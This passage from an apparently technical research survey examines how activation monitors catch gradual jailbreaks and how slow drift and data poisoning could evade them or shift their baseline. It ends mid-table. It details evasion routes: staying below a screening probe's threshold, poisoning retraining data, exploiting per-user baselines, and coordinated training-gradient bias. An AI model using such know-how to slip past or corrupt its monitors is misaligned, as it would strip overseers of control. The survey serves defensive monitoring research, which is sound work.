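| Itkin | Score based on the text and its probabilities | No | Alarm after 11 to 13 tokens when it catches the onset, which is less than a third of the time |

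F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

**SafeDream** takes an activation from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B at each turn and measures it along five fixed directions associated with refusing harmful requests. It combines these five measurements with 64 learned features, and a small classifier turns them into a risk score. CUSUM then adds up how far the score's log-odds exceed their average in benign conversations. If the total is high but not yet conclusive, a second model predicts how the conversation would develop with a hostile user and with a harmless one. A large difference between the two predictions triggers an early alarm.

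On the main benchmark, removing CUSUM from SafeDream increased the average advance warning from 1.11 turns to 1.49 and the share of attacks caught from 88.7% to 93.8%, but increased the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%. A higher threshold might also have reduced false positives in the version without CUSUM, so this comparison doesn't show how much CUSUM helped by accumulating evidence.

The conversations in that benchmark averaged about five turns, which leaves little time for slow drift. Longer conversations would also need a different alarm level, because SafeDream's CUSUM leaves out the usual extra allowance, as does the one Nasvytis and colleagues applied to simulated agents. With ten times as many harmless turns, the total would typically climb about three times as high by chance.

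**Entropy.** Alshaalan and Rodrigues study attacks that add an automatically optimised piece of text to the end of a harmful request. Their detector measures the entropy of the model's prediction at each token,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum covers every possible next token and p is its probability. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible. As its fixed reference, the detector uses the median entropy of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model.

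This study provides the clearest evidence that accumulating readings improves detection. On Llama 2 7B, CUSUM achieved an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for a threshold on single entropy readings. Replacing entropy with a measure of how unexpected each token was raised CUSUM's F1 to 0.87 and the threshold's to 0.73.

The accumulated evidence rose quickly for one family of attacks and more slowly for attacks written in fluent language. Alshaalan and Rodrigues call these patterns "abrupt rise" and "gradual drift". "Gradual drift" describes the accumulated evidence, however. The entropy itself appears to rise when the added text begins and then stay higher, so the fluent attacks resemble a small offset more than a ramp.

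Much of the evidence came from small shifts. Subtracting an allowance of half a standard deviation from each reading lowered F1 on Llama 2 7B from 0.82 to 0.77. The detector also lost its advantage over a simpler one that averages over windows when Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested on a family of attacks they had not used to set the threshold.

*STAR* (2026) uses a similar CUSUM on token probabilities to detect backdoors that change a model's reasoning.

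**Hallucination.** Itkin's detectors gained less from accumulation. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a simple linear classifier took an average of 30.8 tokens to detect the hallucinations it caught. A better classifier, still scoring each token separately, took 17.9. Adding CUSUM reduced this to 13.4, and a network with access to the earlier text reached 11.5, though the last improvement was within the margin of error.

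About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from a better score for each token. The hallucinated passages averaged only 11 tokens, so many would end before CUSUM could add up much evidence. The added text in the entropy study continues to the end of the prompt, so CUSUM can add up evidence over more tokens. An attack that drifts through a long conversation should be closer to the entropy study, provided the score responds to the drift at all.

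Even with these frequent false alarms, Itkin's detectors caught at most about 40% of hallucinations, and the versions with memory caught less than a third. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the answer raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. An operator who tolerated only one false alarm in 10,000 tokens should expect worse results from the same features.

### Changing the speed but not the end point

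No detection experiment has yet varied an attack's speed while holding its end point fixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn attacks, comes closest. It fixed the end point and the number of steps and varied only the spacing between steps, but it measured whether the attack succeeded, not whether a monitor detected it.

Kulkarni's robustness test also falls short of this. Kulkarni moved each recorded activation from the openly harmful turns part of the way back towards the previous turn's activation, then ran the monitor again. Detection fell below 50% only after this removed 80% to 90% of the movement between the two turns. Kulkarni concludes that an attacker who suppressed that much movement would undermine the attack.

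That may be true, but the test involved no real attack. Nobody found text that would produce the edited activations, and no model generated an answer from them. The edits also changed where the activations ended up, so the test measured the effect of a smaller change instead of a slower one.

A proper comparison would need pairs of conversations, one short and one long, that end with the same request and equally harmful answers, along with harmless conversations of both lengths. The final activations might still differ within a pair, and the experimenters would have to measure that difference before attributing a missed attack to its speed.

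## How do deployed activation monitors combine evidence over time?

Most published production monitors combine the scores of a few neighbouring tokens and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a fixed threshold. Their designers mainly wanted to catch short bursts of harmful text in long conversations, and this approach does that well. It also catches a score that keeps rising, because the threshold doesn't move with it. But it is weak against a small, lasting shift, because a short average discards most of the evidence.

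### One answer, five rules

Suppose a probe scores each token of a 1,000-token answer. Scores on harmless tokens average 0, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The average jumps to 6 at token 101 only, returns to 0 through token 200, and then stays at 0.2 for the remaining 800 tokens.

The table compares five rules for combining the scores, each with a threshold that gives a false alarm on about 1% of harmless answers. The CUSUM subtracts 0.1, half the height of the plateau, from each score before adding it. The last two columns are approximate.

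| Rule | Threshold | Spike without noise | Plateau without noise | Chance of catching the spike | Chance of catching the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 4.26 | 6 | 0.2 | 96% | 2% |
| Exponentially weighted average, update rate 0.5 | 2.46 | 3 | 0.2 | 83% | 3% |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 2% | 13% |
| Average of the whole answer | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.16 | 2% | Over 99% |
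| CUSUM | 38 | 5.9 | 80 | 1% | 96% |

The first two rules catch the spike and miss the plateau. The 16-token window usually misses both, because the spike is too short to affect it much and the plateau is too low. Averaging over the whole answer catches the plateau, but only once the answer is complete. On average, CUSUM catches the plateau about 330 tokens after it starts, so it could stop the answer roughly halfway through. The spike adds only 5.9 to CUSUM's total, too little to trigger it, and the total falls back over the next 60 tokens.

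Rules that combine scores over a long span look more effective when the noise is assumed to be independent. If neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.9, the average of the whole answer would catch the plateau only about 12% of the time.

### Why Anthropic shortened the average

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared a long average with a short one, using a linear probe trained to recognise prompts that sought information about biological weapons. Averaged over the whole prompt, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, a language model that needed about 0.6% as much compute to run as the largest. The dangerous passage may be a tiny fraction of a long prompt, so it has little effect on the average.

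They then kept the same training but took an exponentially weighted average of the token scores, with an update rate of 0.5, and used its highest value as the final score. This version added almost no computation, and its performance fell between that of two larger classifiers that take about 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the largest model.

The latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight in this average. It lags a steadily rising score by only one token, so an attacker gains almost nothing from the smoothing by moving slowly. However, the score could level off below the threshold and stay there for the whole prompt.

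This probe also converts each token's score to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging, which hides the early part of a drift. If the converted score rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the average barely changes, although the odds that the probe assigns to harm have grown a hundredfold. The logit, which is the score before conversion, rises from −9.2 to −4.6, so a detector that adds up weak evidence would do better with logits.

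### Smoothing and training in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's later system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, does average logits. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged them over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a stray high score on one token would not get a whole exchange flagged. In use, the monitor keeps an exponentially weighted average instead, which requires storing one number rather than 16. An update rate of about 0.12 would smooth independent noise as much as the 16-token window does.

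This smoothing can also help against slow drift. In the example above, the 16-token window lowers the threshold from 4.26 to 1.03. A ramp of 0.005 per token would then push the average score over the threshold after about 210 tokens instead of 850, including a lag of seven or eight tokens from the window. But if adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.9, averaging 16 tokens reduces the noise by only 22%, compared with 75% for independent scores, so most of the benefit disappears.

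The training method also affects gradual attacks. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score tokens as they arrive. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score of the opening towards 0.5, because the same text appears under both labels. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving position t in an exchange the weight

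wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ is the smoothed logit, the sum covers every position s in the exchange, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. They multiply the usual training penalty at each position by this weight. Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions with a logit of −5, followed by ten with a logit of 3. The last ten get 99.7% of the weight, so training does little to raise the scores of the opening.

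Without a correction like this, whole-conversation labels can cause many false alarms, as they did in Kulkarni's trajectory monitor. But the correction can also let the build-up to a gradual attack keep its low scores, as long as something later scores high. If harm is spread evenly through an exchange, the positions have similar logits and weights, and training raises all the logits. A probe could therefore learn to detect diffuse harm if its training data contained enough of it.

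Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Attacks succeeded least often against a probe with both smoothing and the weighted penalty, and most often against a probe with neither. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best version, which reads every layer of the model. An alarm at any point in the answer counted as a successful defence, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

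### Long prompts at Google

Kramár and colleagues faced the same problem with long inputs when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they trained on short ones and looked for a rule that would still work on long ones.

They began with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. These raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Their weighted averages can also dilute the signal from a short harmful passage. A token with 148 times the weight of each other token gets 13% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.15% in a 100,000-token prompt.

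Their MultiMax probe uses maxima instead:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small network has processed it, and each vₕ is a list of learned weights that measures one feature. The probe takes each feature's highest value across the tokens and adds these values up.

The highest values can come from different tokens, so two different warning signs can both contribute to the score even if they appear thousands of tokens apart. This could help against an attack that leaves different traces at different stages. But a weak sign that appears 1,000 times scores little more than one that appears once, because only its highest value counts.

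The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their main comparison takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

Short windows are a sensible choice for detecting brief signals in long prompts, which is what they were designed to do. With independent noise, 50 tokens that score five standard deviations above normal raise the average of a 100,000-token prompt by 0.0025 standard deviations, which is less than its ordinary variation of 0.0032. A maximum would catch them easily. Short windows are worse at detecting a small offset on every token, because an offset of 0.1 standard deviations shifts the overall average by 32 times its ordinary variation but a ten-token average by only 0.3 times.

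### A memory that depends on the text

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, let training decide how long the memory should be. Their Iris Cyber Probe reads one layer of Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI. It reduces each activation to 64 features and passes them to a minGRU, a small recurrent network that carries 128 numbers from one token to the next. A minGRU updates each number as follows:

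new value = (1 − g) × old value + g × candidate,

where g lies between 0 and 1, and both g and the candidate depend on the current token. This is an exponentially weighted average with an update rate that changes with the text. When g is close to 0, the old value can persist for thousands of tokens. When g is close to 1, the current token replaces it.

The probe can therefore keep an early warning sign or average a weak one over a long stretch. It can't accumulate evidence without limit as CUSUM does, because each number is a weighted average of its starting value and earlier candidate values. It also starts from zero in each conversation.

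Alfano and colleagues used a language model to divide conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and to label each one as harmful or harmless. They trained the probe on over a million of these chunks. They also wanted its score to fall again after the model refuses a harmful request, so that the conversation can continue. Training for this favors discarding old evidence that a detector of slow drift needs.

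They set the thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate dataset caused false alarms. The conversations had a median length of about 19,000 tokens. The table compares three of their probes on new conversations.

| Probe | Memory | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network applied to each token | None | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% |
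| Attention probe | Weighted average of all tokens so far | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Recurrent | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% |

Memory helped the probe locate harm within a conversation but made little difference to how many harmful conversations it caught. Most harmful conversations evidently contained at least one moment that a probe without memory could flag. The attention probe flagged more harmless chunks than any other probe, perhaps because tokens from an earlier harmful request kept a large weight in its average. According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's attention probes add a decay that makes older tokens count for less.

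The results may overstate how well the Iris probe handles gradual attacks. Alfano and colleagues excluded chunks that the labelling model could not classify as harmful or harmless from both the training penalty and the evaluation. Such chunks are most likely in the middle of a gradual attack, when the user's purpose is still unclear.

Alarms also came late in many conversations. Of the 2,828 harmful conversations in the test, the first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56%, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The remaining 6% raised no alarm. Some of the early alarms may have been correct, because when the researchers inspected flagged chunks that were labeled harmless, many appeared to contain harmful content.

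### Drift below the first threshold

A probe can leave the final decision to another classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the full system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The refusal rate is the same in the version they published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

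In this arrangement, a false alarm from the probe uses some computation instead of causing an unnecessary refusal. The operator can therefore set a lower first threshold, which leaves less room for slow drift. If the scores of harmless exchanges followed a bell curve, the threshold would be 3.3 standard deviations above the mean for a probe that flagged 0.05% of them, but only 1.6 for one that flagged 5.5%.

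But if the probe's score never reaches the first threshold, the stronger classifier never receives the exchange. If the probe escalates 90% of gradual attacks and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second classifier would raise that only to 90%. In their 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers might exploit this by targeting the weaker first stage.

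A low probe score can also weaken the second stage. Anthropic's system combines the two logits as

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the system refuses when the final logit exceeds 0, the classifier's logit must exceed 1.22 to trigger a refusal when the probe's is −1, and 3.67 when the probe's is −3. An exchange that barely qualifies for review may therefore be blocked only if the classifier is very confident. However, the two stages make partly different mistakes, and the combination performed better on recorded attacks than either stage alone.

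Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to a probe's score. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combined system made fewer weighted errors than either component alone, although the margins of error were wide. The language model doesn't review drift that stays below the lower threshold. The study covers only user prompts, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect drift that begins in the model's answer.

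OpenAI uses more layers to monitor its models' behaviour inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond to what these layers find.

Later stages can compensate for a probe's short memory only in conversations that reach them. An operator could also send a random sample of unflagged conversations for review. Reviewing 1% of them would eventually expose a common kind of drift, but any particular conversation would have only a 1% chance of being reviewed.

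### Recorded attacks and adaptive ones

Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the company Gray Swan, adapted its attacks to Beam's existing defences. Alfano and colleagues then replayed the successful attacks through the Iris probe. If an alarm by the end of the answer counts as a block, the probe reduced the estimated attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Most of the alarms came before the answer began, so alarms during the answer explain little of the improvement.

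That is a large reduction, but Shade received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. Before the probe was applied, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, and afterwards it still had at least one unflagged success on 16. If an attacker needs to succeed only once, the fall from 77 to 16 is a better measure of the probe's protection than the fall in the average success rate.

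Anthropic's red-teamers attacked the complete two-stage system for about 1,700 hours, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, but no attack that worked on all eight. During official red-teaming of an earlier version with two stages but no probe, no one found a universal jailbreak either, but outside experts later found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

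Researchers have defeated known probes by optimising inputs or training against them, although Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic is also developing monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text, and already runs some in production. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from December 2026, said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It also calls for better activation monitoring because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read only the model's output.

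## Can slow drift change what the monitor regards as normal?

Slow drift can change what a monitor treats as normal if the monitor learns from data that an attacker helps to supply. The size of the change depends mainly on the attacker's share of that data. An attacker with a small, fixed share can move the average of the normal data only a short way, however long the attack lasts, while one who supplies most of the data can move it almost anywhere.

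### Why operators retrain monitors

A monitor with a fixed reference can raise more false alarms as models, users and subjects change, as Shire and Kim's frozen probes did after a model update. Similarly, an intrusion detector may flag harmless network traffic from an application that a company has just installed. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* repeats the usual advice to retrain periodically on newly collected data.

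Retraining gives an attacker a chance to poison the monitor. The attacker first sends inputs that raise no alarm, waits for the operator to retrain the monitor on them, and then attempts something the old monitor would have caught. The poisoned data and the attack can be in different conversations.

### How far can poisoned data move the centre?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, answered this question for a simple anomaly detector. It stores n examples of normal data and computes their average, c, which is the centre. It flags a new example x if

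‖x − c‖ > r,

where r is a fixed radius. Any example inside the radius joins the training data and moves the centre slightly.

They assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector and can add data but not change or delete it. In the worst case, every poisoned example lies just inside the boundary, in the direction of the planned attack. D is the distance the centre has moved in that direction, measured in radii. An attack that starts 0.2 radii outside the boundary escapes detection once D reaches 0.2.

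If the detector keeps every example, each new one has less influence than the last. After i poisoned examples the detector holds n + i examples in total, so the next one moves the centre by only about 1/(n + i) radii. Adding up these steps gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so i ≥ n(e^D − 1).

The number of poisoned examples therefore grows exponentially with the shift.

If the detector keeps only n examples and discards one whenever it adds another, its memory never gets longer. Each poisoned example moves the centre by 1/n radii, and

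D = i/n.

The table compares the two for a detector that starts with 1,000 examples.

| Shift of the centre | Poisoned examples, unlimited memory | Poisoned examples, window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 radii | 51 | 50 |
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory protects the detector well against large shifts but barely protects it against small ones. It also makes the detector slow to adapt to harmless change, even though retraining was meant to help it adapt.

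Kloft and Laskov considered several rules for choosing which example to discard. One subtracts a copy of the current centre, which makes the detector an exponentially weighted average with an update rate of 1/n. The attacker's top speed is then the radius times the update rate, the same limit as in the lag calculation for a moving baseline. Another rule preserves variety by discarding the stored example closest to the new one. In simulations of this rule, the centre still moved at a steady rate, and in high-dimensional data it moved faster than under the simpler rule.

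### Why a limited share stops the drift

These formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that a share v of it is poisoned and the rest is harmless.

A poisoned example always pushes the centre forward by 1/n radii, because the attacker places it relative to the current centre. A harmless example pulls the centre back towards its original position, on average by D/n, so the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. The two balance when

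v × 1 = (1 − v) × D, or D = v/(1 − v).

The expected shift cannot exceed this value, which is about 0.05 radii when 5% of the data is poisoned, 0.11 at 10% and 1 at 50%.

With a window of 1,000 and 5% contamination, the expected shift reaches 61% of the limit after 1,000 new examples and 99% after 5,000. The attacker would gain almost nothing by continuing for another million.

This limit applies to the average outcome, so the centre can move somewhat further by chance, though a longer window reduces this effect. The limit also assumes that the average of the harmless data doesn't change and that the detector accepts all of that data. The second assumption weakens as the attack proceeds, because harmless examples on the far side begin to fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back.

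Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false positive rate. If it exceeds a maximum α, the operator restores a safe version of the detector and switches off updating. The limit on the expected shift becomes

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With 5% contamination and a maximum false positive rate of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on 2,950 harmless web requests recorded at a German research institute, and on 69 attacks of 20 kinds. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

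When the attacker controlled all the new data, replacing at most 35% of a 250-request window was enough to hide any of the 20 attacks tested. According to the formula, if the rest of the traffic were harmless, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of it overall, depending on the attack.

In a simulation, one of the hardest attacks to hide failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. The formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, so the theory was accurate in this case.

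The required shares are low because the attacks were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. A limit of 0.05 radii would only narrowly have stopped the closest of them. Operators therefore need to know how far real attacks lie from the boundary before they can decide how much contamination to tolerate.

### Boiling frogs in network traffic

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known work on gradual poisoning. It studied a monitor for Abilene, an American network with 12 main nodes. The monitor learned the spread of normal traffic as well as its centre, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It treated variation along the top four directions as normal and raised an alarm if too much traffic lay outside them.

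The attacker in this study controlled one node and planned to flood a particular route. During the week before the flood, the node added irregular extra traffic to that route. PCA then counted variation along the route as normal, which helped hide the flood.

Without poisoning, the monitor missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the extra traffic instead grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attack escaped detection half the time. Rubinstein and colleagues called this slower method "Boiling Frog". It needs much less extra traffic but takes moderately longer, according to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009).

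In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) compared attacks that grew by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. The two faster attacks raised the miss rate significantly within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

Kloft and Laskov's limit doesn't apply to this kind of detector, because their radius is fixed. Consider a detector that measures one quantity, accepts anything within k standard deviations of the mean, and recalculates the standard deviation σ each week. If harmless data have a variance of 1 and a share v of the data lies right at the edge, on both sides, then

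new σ² = (1 − v) + v k² σ².

With 5% contamination and k = 3, the standard deviation σ settles at 1.31. With k = 5, the last term grows faster than the harmless data can offset, and σ increases every week without limit. Each retraining widens the range of data the detector accepts at the next retraining.

Robust statistics can prevent this by using measures that extreme values can't dominate. Poisoning 5% of the data can move the median of a bell curve by only about 0.07 standard deviations, however extreme the poisoned values are. Placing them far out on both sides raises the median distance from the centre by about 6%.

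*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) defends the PCA detector by finding the normal directions with a robust version of PCA and setting the alarm threshold differently. Nelson reports that it performed about as well as ordinary PCA on clean data. When poisoning added 10% to the traffic, the ordinary detector became much worse at separating attacks from normal traffic, while the robust one was only slightly affected. The simpler idea of using more principal components had not helped.

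### Are neural detectors harder to poison?

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reached a more optimistic conclusion about industrial control systems. It studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. The detector monitored sensors in a small water-treatment plant and was retrained on new readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify readings.

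They tried to hide ten recorded attacks, but most were too large to hide at full size. Four got through when scaled down. Adding two related sensors to the detector blocked three of the four. The other had been below the alarm threshold even before poisoning, and a stricter threshold stopped it.

Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical laws protected the detector. For example, a false water level has to agree with the flow into the tank. They also suggest that the network was too small to learn an exception for the attack without raising false alarms on normal readings.

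Two years later, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, largely reversed this finding. They recreated seven of the water-treatment attacks by altering normal readings, and hid all seven from a detector that read two time steps at once and six from one that read 30. In tests on artificial signals, they found that unlimited time would let them hide almost any attack that the network's output range allowed.

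Many of the artificial attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of network, although it did reduce that network's error on the attack.

The later result fits Kloft and Laskov's analysis better than the earlier one does. The tests did not cap the attacker's share of the new data, so there was little to stop a patient attacker. The 2020 detector's resistance may have depended on the particular attacks and sensors.

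A lower alarm threshold, a longer input window, and two detectors running side by side each made poisoning harder in the 2022 study. The last defence looked especially promising, because hiding one artificial attack took 62 poisoned samples against both detectors together, compared with eight against a detector with a short window and five against one with a longer window. Lengthening the window reduced ordinary detection performance only slightly, with F1 falling from 0.85 to about 0.83.

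The detector realistically had to be retrained. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which normal drift made a detector trained on the older data useless.

### What this means for activation monitors

Users can change activations only through text, which gives an activation monitor some of the protection that physical laws give an industrial monitor. But nobody has shown that this restriction prevents users from moving activations far enough to poison the monitor.

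The v/(1 − v) limit is also weaker than it looks, because in a space with thousands of dimensions the radius is much longer than the standard deviation along any one direction. Suppose normal activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 independent directions, and the threshold for the squared distance is three standard deviations above its mean. The radius is then about 66, so 5% contamination could shift the centre by up to 3.5 standard deviations along one direction.

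The poisoned activations could shift it that far only if they had almost no ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions, and natural text is unlikely to produce such activations. With ordinary variation, half of them would raise an alarm at about 16.5 standard deviations out, which lowers the limit on the shift to about 0.9. For a Mahalanobis detector, retraining the covariance matrix is riskier than retraining the mean, because 5% contamination starts to inflate the spread without limit at 4.5 standard deviations, far below 16.5.

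The attacker's share of the baseline data depends on how the operator groups conversations. Someone who sends 1,000 of a service's 10 million daily conversations supplies 0.01% of the data for a shared baseline, and could shift its centre by at most about 0.0001 radii. If the operator keeps a separate baseline for each subject, those 1,000 conversations could make up a third of the data on a subject with only 2,000 others, which raises the limit to half a radius. If the operator keeps a separate baseline for each user, the attacker supplies all the data for their own, and no limit applies.

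Separate baselines remove ordinary variation between users and subjects, which makes small offsets easier to detect, but they also give each attacker more influence over the baseline that applies to them.

Labelling production data by hand is expensive, so an operator may be tempted to let the monitor do it, treating everything that raises no alarm as harmless. Both industrial studies retrained this way. This method keeps obvious attacks out of the training data, but an attack the monitor misses goes in as an example of harmless text.

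Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful and the monitor misses 100 of them. Those 100 make up only 0.01% of the data labelled harmless, too little to move an average noticeably. But a flexible probe can learn exceptions for particular kinds of text. If the 100 missed attacks resemble each other, and only 20 harmless conversations resemble them, five-sixths of the examples of that kind are attacks. Retraining on them would lower the probe's scores for the attacks it already misses. A cap on the overall share of poisoned data gives little protection against this.

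Self-labelling can also damage a monitor without an attacker. Suppose an anomaly detector discards scores more than two standard deviations from the mean and recalculates the standard deviation from what remains. Removing the extremes lowers the standard deviation, so the next threshold is tighter and the detector discards more. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false positive rate rises from 4.6% and settles at about 15%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it rises only from 0.27% to about 0.31%.

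A separate source of labels avoids the most direct form of this feedback. Alfano and colleagues, for example, used a language model to label the training conversations for their cyber probe. The probe's misses then don't automatically become its training labels, but an attack that the language model also misses is still mislabeled.

### Innocent drift and contamination

Most drift in production data is probably benign, like the persona drift in therapy-like conversations. Conversations between AI agents can drift too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites research in which telling interacting AI agents to debate made their personas less stable.

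Drift can be dangerous even when nobody is trying to break the model's safety rules. In one case study by Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether this position on the axis predicts harmful responses. They asked models to play one of 275 roles and answer an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. Models gave harmful responses more often when their first answer was further from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

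A monitor retrained on such conversations could therefore learn to treat a risky state as normal without any poisoning. The same problem could affect a defence proposed by Lu and colleagues, which stops activations from moving too far from the assistant end. They set the limit at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded responses, and it cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' capabilities. If an operator kept recalculating that percentile from live traffic, a rise in emotional conversations would loosen the limit.

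The activations alone may not show whether an attacker caused the drift. Suppose the average activation in conversations about loneliness moves by half a standard deviation in a month. Users' concerns may have changed, or a group may have sent thousands of conversations to move the baseline. If both would produce the same distribution of activations, which an attacker has good reason to aim for, no statistical test on those activations can tell them apart.

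Kloft and Laskov's check on false positives doesn't resolve this. It can show that the current reference no longer fits harmless data, but a routine model update could cause the same mismatch. Attackers may also target the tools that detect drift. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on the machine-learning tools that detect when malware has changed.

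Telling the two causes apart usually requires information from outside the activations. An operator can check whether the drift began with a model update, whether a few accounts supplied most of the unusual conversations, and whether those conversations led to harmful answers. An attacker can spread the conversations over many accounts, so not finding a few dominant accounts is only weak evidence that there was no attack. Having people read a random sample of the new data gives better evidence, but they may see nothing wrong with a conversation written only to shift the baseline.

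## Can a model be changed over many training steps without detection?

Someone who can influence training can change the model itself, rather than what its monitor treats as normal. Small changes can build up unnoticed if the defender compares each step only with the one before. They are much harder to hide from a defender who keeps track of earlier steps or has a trusted copy of the original model. Backdoors, which don't change a model's behaviour until a trigger appears, can be hard to find even for that defender.

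### A theorem about memory

The clearest result comes from distributed training, in which a server trains one model using many computers, called workers. In each round, every worker computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model's weights to reduce its errors. The server combines the gradients to update the model. It may combine them with a robust rule, such as taking the median instead of the average, to limit the influence of bad workers.

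A robust rule can limit the damage in any one round, but bad workers can coordinate over many rounds, pushing in the same direction each time by less than the ordinary noise. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule can fully prevent this if it ignores history. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the model's expected error stays above the best possible by at least the order of

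δσ²/μ.

Here δ is the share of bad workers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, and μ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the error rises around the best model. Training longer doesn't remove this error. The proof requires at least about 60 bad workers for a million rounds.

A small example shows why a rule needs to use data from earlier rounds. Suppose that in each round about 10% of the workers send a gradient of 3.2 and the rest send 0. If every worker is honest and has a one-in-ten chance of drawing 3.2, the true average is 0.32. If instead 10% of the workers are attackers who always send 3.2, the true average is 0. A rule based only on the current round has the same inputs in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

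A server that keeps a record of which worker sent each gradient can easily tell an attacker from an honest worker. An honest worker would draw ten large gradients in a row only once in 10 billion attempts, while an attacker would send them every time.

The paper's remedy is momentum, where each worker sends the server an exponentially weighted average of its gradients instead of only the latest one. The momentum β is the weight each update gives to the old average, and the new gradient gets the remaining 1 − β. Averaging reduces independent noise by a factor of √((1 + β)/(1 − β)) but leaves a constant bias unchanged, so the bias becomes larger relative to the noise. The table shows the effect for a bias of 0.3 standard deviations.

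| Momentum β | Reduction in noise | Bias, in standard deviations of the remaining noise | Rounds until 90% of the bias appears |
|---|---|---|---|
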